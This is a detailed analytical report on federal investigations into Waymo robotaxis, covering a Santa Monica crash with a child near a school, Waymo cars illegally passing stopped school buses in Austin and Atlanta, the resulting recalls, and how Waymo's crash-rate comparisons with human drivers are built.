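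So Waymo proposed what to remove, and a blank shows only that the company claimed confidentiality. The Chief Counsel can reject a claim, but NHTSA is cautious about releasing anything a company has marked confidential. In 2025, Tesla claimed that all its answers about its robotaxis in Texas were confidential. According to Reuters reporter David Shepardson, NHTSA responded that federal law limits its freedom to publish material marked this way.

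Waymo has good reason to protect some of this material, because competitors could learn from a detailed account of how its software recognises children. It has a much weaker case for hiding the number of trips through school zones, because California already publishes how many rides Waymo completes each month. A competitor would also probably gain little from knowing how fast one car was going on 24th Street.

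The redactions will make NHTSA's decision hard to assess. If the agency closes the case, it will normally publish a short summary of its reasons, but outsiders will not be able to check them against the speed data, the number of school-zone trips or the other incidents that Waymo disclosed.

### The NTSB's investigation

The NTSB may publish more of the evidence. It normally opens a docket before or alongside its final report, including interview transcripts, photographs, technical analyses and vehicle data. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the docket showed how the software had classified her at each stage from 5.6 seconds before impact. A similar timeline for Santa Monica would show when the car detected the girl, when it began to brake and whether it had exceeded 15 mph on the approach.

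A final report usually includes the facts, an analysis, findings, the probable cause and recommendations. The parties, here Waymo and the Santa Monica police, can propose findings, but only the Board's members vote on the result. In the Tempe case, the Board found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's weak safety procedures, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lack of oversight. A report on Santa Monica could likewise cite both the girl's mid-block crossing and the car's speed as factors in the crash.

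The NTSB does not decide who is legally to blame, and federal law bars courts from using its accident reports as evidence in claims for damages. Its preliminary report on the Santa Monica crash describes the events and says that investigators are still determining the probable cause.

At least one local article nevertheless presented the preliminary report as largely clearing the car. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton (2026) writes that the report "concludes that a Waymo robotaxi did not behave recklessly". The headline is neutral, but the article's web address contains the word "absolves", possibly left over from an earlier version. The NTSB reached no such conclusion. It gave the car's speed and the two speed limits without comparing them, and wrote that the car braked, but not that it braked hard or detected the child promptly. The report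 also does not discuss how difficult such situations are for automated cars, although Newton says it does.

Newton also wrongly says that school zones have an automatic 15 mph limit, and concludes that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. California's usual school limit was 25 mph, and no published data show the car's speed inside the 15 mph stretch. The Santa Monica Daily Press covered the same report more carefully and noted that the findings could change.

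### The earlier inquiry, PE24016

NHTSA has already completed one broad inquiry, PE24016, into how Waymo's fifth-generation cars drive. When the agency opened it in May 2024, it listed 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, with no reported injuries (NHTSA, 2024). The cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, or appeared to break traffic rules.

Waymo had reported the crashes, but NHTSA found other incidents in public posts. Its first letter to the company, ten days later, links to clips on Reddit, X, YouTube and Instagram. In one, a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. The letter added nine incidents to the original 22, including a collision with a utility pole in Phoenix two days before. On 11 June, the day Waymo's first answers were due, NHTSA (2024) sent it a second set of questions. NHTSA may also send more questions in PE26001.

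NHTSA had gathered 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, by the time it closed the case, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, on the website CarComplaints. The case began with 22 reports, so one that opens with a single report could also grow.

Waymo carried out two recalls in the meantime. According to Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), they covered 672 vehicles in 2024, after the utility pole crash, and 1,212 in May 2025, for failing to avoid barriers such as chains and gates. *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, after 14 months, without further action, citing both recalls and its own analysis of the data.

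Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises companies in the industry, was too generous to Waymo in describing this as a finding of "no systemic safety violations". Each recall was a formal notice of a safety defect in the software, and NHTSA had less reason to act because Waymo had already issued the recalls.

The second recall also came late. Every affected car had the new software by 26 December 2024, according to NHTSA (2025), but Waymo did not report the recall until 12 May 2025. The five-day deadline for reporting a defect starts only when a company decides that a defect exists, and a company can update its software without making that decision. Koopman (2026), in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, asks why Waymo did not treat such fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it tells NHTSA about them at all. The complaint is reasonable, because outsiders can't question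 whether a fix works if they don't know about it.

| | PE24016 | PE26001 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 13 May 2024 | 28 January 2026 |
| Estimated vehicles at opening | 444 | 3,067 |
| Incidents at opening | 22, including 17 crashes | 1 crash |
| Injuries at opening | None | 1, minor |
| Main concern | Hitting fixed objects and disobeying traffic controls | Caution near a school |
| Status in early December 2026 | Closed in July 2025 after two recalls | Open |

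### When software works as designed

NHTSA could find a defect even if the Santa Monica car did what Waymo designed it to do. Federal law defines motor vehicle safety as protection from unreasonable risk caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance. For example, an intact, well-made fuel tank can be defective because its designers put it where a rear-end crash will rupture it.

Waymo has already recalled software over its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses, which it reported to NHTSA as a safety defect. The problem was connected with a deliberate choice, as Waymo told the agency it had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles.

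It is much harder to say what the software should have done on 24th Street. In PE24016, NHTSA objected to collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", and it is clear without a detailed standard that a car shouldn't drive into a gate. With school buses, NHTSA can refer to traffic law, and it told Waymo that it was investigating whether the cars could follow the laws on stopped buses (NHTSA, 2025). But the only legal limits on how fast a car can pass a queue of cars outside a school are the posted limit and the general duty to drive prudently.

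NHTSA has investigated a robotaxi company over "appropriate caution" before. In 2023 it examined whether Cruise's cars took such caution around pedestrians, after two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, according to Chapman's *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis*. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis* notes that the agency closed the case without further action, weeks after General Motors had decided to shut Cruise down, so the outcome gives Waymo little guidance on how much caution is enough.

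The speed data could make NHTSA's decision easier. If the car exceeded 15 mph in the stretch with the lower limit because its map was wrong, the agency would be dealing with an ordinary software fault. If the car obeyed both limits, NHTSA would have to argue that obeying them was not enough. Waymo could reply that its car was 8 mph under the limit and slower than many human drivers near schools. NHTSA's best answer would probably be that slowing to 10 mph past a school queue adds only a few seconds to a trip, and that a risk is easier to call unreasonable when reducing it takes so little time.

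One crash is also weak evidence of a defect under the test a federal appeals court set in 1975. In a case about General Motors truck wheels, the court held that a defect involves a "significant number of failures", meaning more than a trivial number. Yet every car with the same software will tend to approach a school queue in the same way, so the behaviour could recur every school morning even if it almost never injures anyone. NHTSA would have to decide whether to count each risky pass as a failure, or only the collision.

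### How the two cases could end

NHTSA could close PE26001, perhaps because it finds that the car had slowed for the school or because Waymo has already changed the software. When NHTSA closes a preliminary evaluation, it usually adds that it has not ruled out a defect. It could instead upgrade PE26001 to an engineering analysis, which it never did with PE24016.

PE24016 suggests that a recall by Waymo is more likely than an order from NHTSA. The repair would probably be a software update that makes the cars slow down more around schools at certain hours. Waymo could restrict its cars until the update was ready. When it recalled cars that might drive into floodwater, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). Around schools, it could lower the cars' speed on the surrounding streets at drop-off time, or move drop-off points a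 street or two away.

If Waymo issues a recall over how its vehicles drive near schools and NHTSA closes the case, the agency could still review whether the fix worked. It began such a review of Waymo's school bus update in November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations. It might, for example, ask Waymo to adopt a rule for passing school queues or ask Santa Monica to extend the 15 mph zone.

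Neither agency has said when it will finish. If NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, takes as long as PE24016 did, it will close in late March 2027. The NTSB's Tempe investigation took 20 months. If its Santa Monica investigation takes as long, the final report will come out in about September 2027. NHTSA may therefore decide before the NTSB publishes its evidence.

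## Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses for months before a Waymo car hit the girl in Santa Monica. These cases are easier to judge than the crash, because a driver who meets a school bus with flashing red lights normally has to stop and stay stopped, while nobody can say exactly how slowly a careful driver would have passed the queue on 24th Street.

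### The duty to stop

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children (Education Week, 2026). The bus driver switches on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a stop sign hinged to the left side of the bus. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a long bar on the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. In Texas, drivers approaching from either direction must stop before they reach the bus. They must wait until the bus moves, its driver waves them through or the signals stop.

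The rule protects children who cross in front of the bus after getting off, because the bus hides them from other drivers until they step out past its corner.

The rule is harder for software to follow than it looks, because a car can leave an ordinary stop sign once the way is clear but must wait at a school bus for as long as the signals are on, even if the lane ahead is empty. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, said that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The car also has to recognise flashing lights and a moving sign from several angles, including some where the bus hides the sign.

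The rules also vary by road and state. Drivers on the far side of a divided road usually don't have to stop, and states differ on four-lane roads without a divider. The software therefore has to apply the right state's rule and determine whether the strip down the middle of the road counts as a divider. If the car stopped every time as a precaution, it could cause a crash behind it on a fast divided road.

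### The Atlanta video

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its lights flashing and both arms extended, and children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first. It then steered round the front corner of the bus, crossed in front of it and drove down its whole left side, passing close to the children and then past the stop arm.

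The local station WXIA-TV broadcast video of the incident that month, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. On 17 October, NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, based on that one media report.

Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign (Korosec, 2025, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). That is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. But the car had a school bus in front of it, with a bar sticking out of the bumper and children getting off, and most human drivers would have understood the scene without seeing the sign. The stop arm should also have come into view as the car rounded the front of the bus.

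### Nineteen violations in Austin

The largest public record comes from Austin, because the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A contractor's software flags possible violations, and the contractor's staff filter them. The district's police then decide whether to mail a ticket to the vehicle's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo is the registered owner of its driverless taxis. The fine is $300 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*).

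On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, the Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In the letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

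Waymo declined. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo's resistance is understandable, since the demand would have closed the service for more than eight hours of the working day, including both rush hours. But there were less disruptive precautions. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suggested avoiding scheduled bus stops when buses use them, treating every stationary school bus as if it were loading, or putting human safety drivers back in the cars. Waymo may have tried some of these, but it has not announced any.

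The district also argued that Waymo's software fix was failing, because five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. But Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some or all of the five violations may therefore have involved cars with the old software, which weakens the district's argument. Waymo is partly to blame for the confusion if it gave that assurance on the day it began the installation.

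The violations continued after every car had the update. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News.

### What Waymo said was wrong

NHTSA had meanwhile begun to press for a recall. On 24 November the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles.

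In the filing, Waymo traced the defect to the feature that keeps its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, as Waymo told NHTSA, "in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". The later update gave waiting for the bus's signals priority over getting out of its way, and made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

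So a change to one part of the software had made a harmless feature in another part dangerous. This supports Koopman's point that Waymo's good record over more than 100 million miles doesn't prove that a newer version of its software will stop for a school bus, since its cars drove most of those miles on older versions. Koopman also speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained network does most of the driving, but the filing doesn't confirm this.

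He doubts that the defect explains the videos. Waymo described cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then set off again, but in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. He adds that a loading bus is stationary, so a car can't really impede it.

He seems to be at least partly right, judging by Waymo's own numbers. The company linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then. Unless Waymo failed to match some tickets to its logs, at least seven of the Austin violations had another cause, and an update aimed at the priority-vehicle problem might not have prevented them.

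Waymo also told NHTSA that the defect had caused no collisions, and that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people were working normally when the cars passed the buses. No one has contradicted the first statement, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that no Waymo car had struck a child in the Austin incidents. The second statement is much less reassuring, because a child in front of the bus may be hidden from the sensors. The sensors on the car that hit the child in Santa Monica were presumably working normally too. With the reaction time and braking estimated for that car, a car passing a bus at 25 mph would need about 12 m to stop, roughly the length of a full-size school bus.

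### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented incident happened on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it based on video.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and an eastbound left-turn lane. It has no divider, so drivers on both sides had to stop. The speed limit is 35 mph. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

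An empty Waymo car, coming the other way in the left eastbound through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop. (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) wrongly places it behind the bus.) Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the vehicle behind it.

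Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and Waymo's was the only one that the NTSB identified as automated. Nobody hit anyone.

The Waymo car acted correctly until it received a wrong answer from a remote agent more than a thousand miles away. Its software was uncertain enough to send the agent a question, but then treated the one-word reply as permission to go. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. The image may have been poor or captured between flashes of the bus's lights, or the agent may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. Investigators will want to know how long the agent had to look and whether the question came with live video or a still image.

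The recall addressed a failure in which a car set off because its software classified it as being in the way. This car set off for a different reason, so it would have passed the bus even if the November update had worked perfectly. A safer design would let an agent tell the car to keep waiting, but not tell it to go while its cameras still detected a stop arm. An unnecessary wait usually lasts less than a minute.

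NHTSA had already seen the possible weakness when it wrote to Waymo on 3 December. Its letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed past one. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the day of the Santa Monica crash, according to Education Week. It also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported that the Board later added an incident from 25 March, in which a Waymo car passed a bus while children were boarding. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations.

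### Whether the update worked

Austin's figures suggest that the update helped but did not solve the problem. The district had counted 19 violations by 14 November and 24 by mid-January. By early March it had issued 25 tickets, according to Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, in The Texas Tribune. That is six more than the November count in roughly 13 school weeks, or about one every two weeks, compared with three every two weeks before the update.

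NHTSA was not satisfied, and on 6 November 2026 it replaced PE25013 with recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. In the opening document, quoted by Bot Mutiny, NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025. According to Claims Journal, the agency will check the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

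The published counts do not add up to that majority. If NHTSA included all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, and Austin accounts for only about seven of those. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, but the news reports do not give their dates. Either many incidents have not been made public, or NHTSA counted differently. Its document lists only eight citations from Austin and withholds the total as confidential. NHTSA's statement makes it more likely that the known cases are only a small part of the total, as Koopman argued in January. He reasoned that most places do not have cameras on their school buses.

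NHTSA's statement shows that the cars kept passing stopped school buses after Waymo had declared the repair complete. The update could still have sharply reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while NHTSA had almost a year to learn of later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, it is good evidence of progress. At the winter rate of one violation every two weeks, its cars would have committed about nine more in Austin alone between April and early November, excluding the summer holiday, and they would be extremely unlikely to have none by chance.

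But Waymo referred only to citations, which a car gets only if a camera or a police officer catches a violation, so the claim is little evidence of how its cars behave in cities where buses have no cameras. Waymo also did not say whether its cars had become better at stopping for buses or now avoided them at school hours. Either would protect children, but only better stopping would show that the software can handle a bus the car encounters unexpectedly.

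St-Pierre reported that Waymo also said it welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time. That is reasonable, because the company has presumably replaced the November 2025 software several times, so NHTSA is now examining a repair that may no longer be in the cars. But under the present procedure Waymo could announce a fix, report it as complete and keep receiving tickets for months, and the query is the only formal check on whether the fix worked.

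### Better than human drivers, or ten times worse

In December 2025 Waymo said that its November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*. Waymo repeated the claim to Education Week in late January, after several more violations, and added that its cars met thousands of school buses every week. Its Safety Board reviewed figures on how often humans pass school buses before deciding on the recall, so the company has made some comparison, but outsiders can't check the claim because Waymo has not published the rates behind it.

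Koopman reached the opposite conclusion and called the cars "10x worse" than they needed to be. He divided Waymo's 24 violations by its 200 cars in Austin and got 12%. He put the figure for other drivers at about 1%, based on the district's more than 7,000 citations in an area with about 700,000 residents and roughly two cars per household.

His arithmetic is right, but comparing the rates per car is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives all day. In October 2025 Waymo's fleet of about 2,000 cars drove two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car. An ordinary American car drives about 220 miles a week. The table uses those distances, along with 700,000 ordinary cars (the number Koopman's 1% implies) and a 16-week school term for the 7,000 citations.

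| Comparison in Austin | Waymo | Other drivers | Waymo relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per car, August to mid-January (Koopman) | 12% | 1% | 12 times as high |
| Violations per million miles, before the update | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 times as high |
| Violations per million miles, after the update, to early March | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 times as high |

By these rough numbers, Waymo's cars were clearly worse than human drivers before the update, though not ten times worse, and about as good afterwards. The last row is based on six violations, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly twice it.

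The mileage comparison is biased in both directions. Much human driving is on freeways, where school buses do not stop for children, so people's rate on ordinary streets is higher than 2.8. Robotaxis cover many of their miles late at night and at weekends, when no school buses are running, which lowers their rate. I would not rely on the table to decide which driver is better after the update.

Koopman also argues that people learn from tickets and Waymo does not. He quotes Pickford, who said that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first term did not get a second ticket. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only about 1% of cars get a ticket in a term, about 99% of ticketed drivers would avoid another by chance, even if they learned nothing from the fine. It is also unclear whether violations have fallen overall. School Transportation News compares a little over 7,000 violations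 with 10,000 to 12,000 a year before the cameras, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported more than 6,700 citations since August, so the lower figure probably covers only part of a year.

A national comparison would be more favorable to Waymo. Education Week cites an estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 13 passes per million miles, well above Waymo's rate in Austin even before the update. But estimates like this usually scale up bus drivers' counts from a single day and include passes that would never lead to a ticket, whereas the contractor and the police had reviewed and confirmed all 19 of Waymo's violations.

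The failure rate should be calculated per encounter with a stopped school bus that has its signals on. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public. If the cars meet thousands a week, even several failures a week would be a rate well under 1%. The rate for human drivers is harder to get because it requires counting the drivers who stopped as well as those who did not. Austin's bus cameras might be able to supply that count.

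Koopman's standard is a careful and competent driver, not an average one. A careful driver who sees a stop arm does not pass the bus, and Waymo's cars failed to meet that standard at least 25 times in Austin.

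## What Waymo's crash record shows about children near schools

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. But most of it comes from driving that wasn't near schools, so it can't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers at drop-off time.

### The figures through June 2026

On its website, Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The latest update, which Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered in September, runs through June 2026. By then the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 67 million of them in Los Angeles.

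| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on graphs, and it shows none for pedestrians. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation on the crash counts, which estimates how far a count of rare events could vary by chance. They don't account for faults in the comparison.

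The Santa Monica collision should be one of the seven pedestrian cases, because Waymo includes every crash it reported to NHTSA with at least a minor injury. The version of the page with data through December 2025 listed five pedestrian cases, against 66 expected. The first half of 2026 therefore seems to have added two, against about 27 expected, though part of that increase comes from adding Atlanta to the comparison.

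Waymo performs worst on injuries of any kind in Los Angeles, which includes Santa Monica. Its cars had 0.86 injury crashes per million miles there, 65% below the 2.49 for human drivers. They had no serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about ten. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that the number of Waymo crashes in the city had tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile had fallen.

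### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo starts with the crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates and divides them by the miles people drove there. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, so that it compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets.

It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's figures count each Waymo car in a crash, so comparing them with the human rate of 1.9 crashes would make the cars look much worse than they are.

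The next step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police do not hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the reduction for pedestrians would be about 89%. The correction may well be too large for child pedestrians, because the 32% is a national estimate for all injury crashes, and drivers who hit a child may be more likely to call the police than drivers in a minor collision between two cars. Even so, Waymo's advantage is far too big for this to explain it.

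Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so its estimate of the human rate is probably too low. But it counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that says so, which could make its own rate too low as well. That row of the table has only about three crashes, so one or two missing reports would noticeably change the rate.

Finally, Waymo weights the comparison toward the parts of each county where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. Quartz (2026) overstated the similarity when it described the comparison as one with humans "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe". The weighting uses areas of the map, not routes, and the human mileage is an annual average that isn't adjusted for time of day. Quartz also noted analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

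The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it represents the people now on the road rather than the careful driver Koopman has in mind. Waymo writes that these statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, which is close to the question NHTSA has to answer.

### The effect of time and place

In July 2026 Waymo announced two more detailed studies of where and when people crash, both summarised in its *Not All Miles are Equal*. The first covers fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city. Waymo has not yet driven enough to compare its own rate of fatal crashes, so the study sets a baseline for later use.

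The second study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, bears more directly on schools. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic data from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human drivers' crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., at two to six times the average. Those hours account for 1.5% of human driving and about four times that share of Waymo's. People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, depending on crash severity.

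Against this stricter benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer serious or fatal ones (78% to 100%) across 127 million miles to September 2025. The injury-crash figure on Waymo's website is also 82%, although the benchmark there does not account for time of day, so late-night driving does not seem to distort the overall result much.

By Waymo's count, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. More than half of those avoided crashes, 189, would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when schools are closed and many of the worst human drivers are on the road. At 8:30 on a school morning, the typical human driver is more likely to be sober, so it is harder for Waymo to have fewer crashes than human drivers.

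Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes in every period that Scanlon and colleagues examined, which probably included weekday mornings. For serious injuries, the difference was significant only late in the evening and overnight. The published summary has no separate results for pedestrians at any time of day.

### Who did the research

Waymo's staff wrote both July studies and run the comparison on its website. Waymo also cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports, but Waymo took part in that research too.

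The best independent study is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the description of each Waymo crash and removed those too trivial for a reasonable person to have reported to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human side. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, although the methods differ a good deal.

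The study has too little data to show whether Waymo hits pedestrians less often than human drivers do. Only one Waymo collision with a pedestrian met the test, which puts Waymo's rate 76% below the human one, with a confidence interval from 97% below to 69% above. The strong evidence on pedestrians therefore comes only from Waymo's own analysis. Waymo publishes the crash and mileage files behind that analysis, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and the crash descriptions.

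*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), another independent paper, addresses the common objection that robotaxis hurt fewer people because they are often empty. It compares crashes of driverless cars from several companies with a national sample of human-driver crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless-car crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driver crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This biases the figures for all injuries but hardly affects those for pedestrians, because an empty car can hurt a child in the street as badly as a full one.

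### How a good average can hide a bad setting

The example below divides Waymo's seven pedestrian cases and the 93 expected ones between schools and everywhere else. The totals are real, but the split is invented.

| Setting | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past schools at drop-off and pick-up | 1 | 3 | 3 times as high |
| Everywhere else | 92 | 4 | 96% lower |
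| All driving | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |

In this example, the fleet injures pedestrians outside schools at three times the human rate, yet the overall figure is exactly the one Waymo publishes. Driving past schools at those hours is such a small part of the total that even a bad record there would barely change the overall figure. The true split could equally favour Waymo, with Santa Monica the only case outside a school.

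A car might do well in general and still do badly near a school. Much of Waymo's advantage comes from reacting quickly and never being drunk or distracted, but safety outside a school depends more on slowing down for children who are still out of sight. A good average also hid a specific fault with school buses, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone does not appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

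It would take a very long time to tell from injury counts whether Waymo is safer than human drivers near schools. If human drivers would average one case outside schools over the same driving, a fleet exactly as safe would still have three or more about 8% of the time, so even the bad record in the table could be bad luck. If the Santa Monica crash is Waymo's only case, human drivers would need to have caused about six over the same amount of school driving to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate was lower. Under the table's assumptions, Waymo would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles in total without injuring another child outside a school.

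The Santa Monica crash is also a biased sample, because it is the reason people are asking about schools. Any rare setting will look dangerous if someone singles it out after a crash there.

### Searching for other collisions with children

A rate for schools needs a count of the children hit and a count of the times the cars drove past. Neither is public.

When it opened PE26001, NHTSA listed only the Santa Monica crash, but that does not mean there were no others in 2025 or 2026.

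Waymo's list of injury crashes up to June 2026 includes seven with pedestrians and nine with cyclists. If the Santa Monica collision is one of the seven, at most six others involved an injured child on foot. Some of the cyclist crashes may also have involved children. The list excludes collisions in which nobody reported an injury.

The federal crash files should also contain the uninjured cases, because companies must report any crash that involves a pedestrian. But the files do not appear to have a field for the pedestrian's age, so a researcher would have to find children through the written descriptions. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions had something blacked out, and some were blacked out completely. Companies also leave out important facts. Jang used a language model to classify, from the descriptions alone, whether each crash was worth reporting to the police.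 The model classified 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury as not worth reporting, because their descriptions never mentioned the injury. Descriptions may also mention a pedestrian without saying that the pedestrian was a child.

A researcher could still draw up a shortlist of possible cases. Waymo (2025) publishes a file that links each crash in its comparison to the federal report number, and the current version adds the day and location, which the federal files leave out. The researcher could select pedestrian collisions that happened near a school at drop-off or pick-up time on school days, then ask the local police how old each pedestrian was. Postcodes are missing for part of 2025 because NHTSA removed them from its form in June and restored them in September.

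The reports also need careful reading, because a collision between a robotaxi and a pedestrian is often less serious than it sounds. Teoh and colleagues found 39 such collisions across all companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person might have reported only six to the police. In some crashes, the person had walked or ridden into the car.

### Counting the times a car passes a school

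NHTSA has asked Waymo how often its cars drive through school zones and stop there for passengers. A plain total of those trips could mislead, because Waymo's cars do a lot of driving at night, and passing an empty school at 2 a.m. doesn't show how they behave at 8:30 in the morning. If the total includes many such passes, the crash rate will look reassuringly low for the same reason that the citywide average does. A count limited to school days, at the hours when children arrive and leave, would be more useful.

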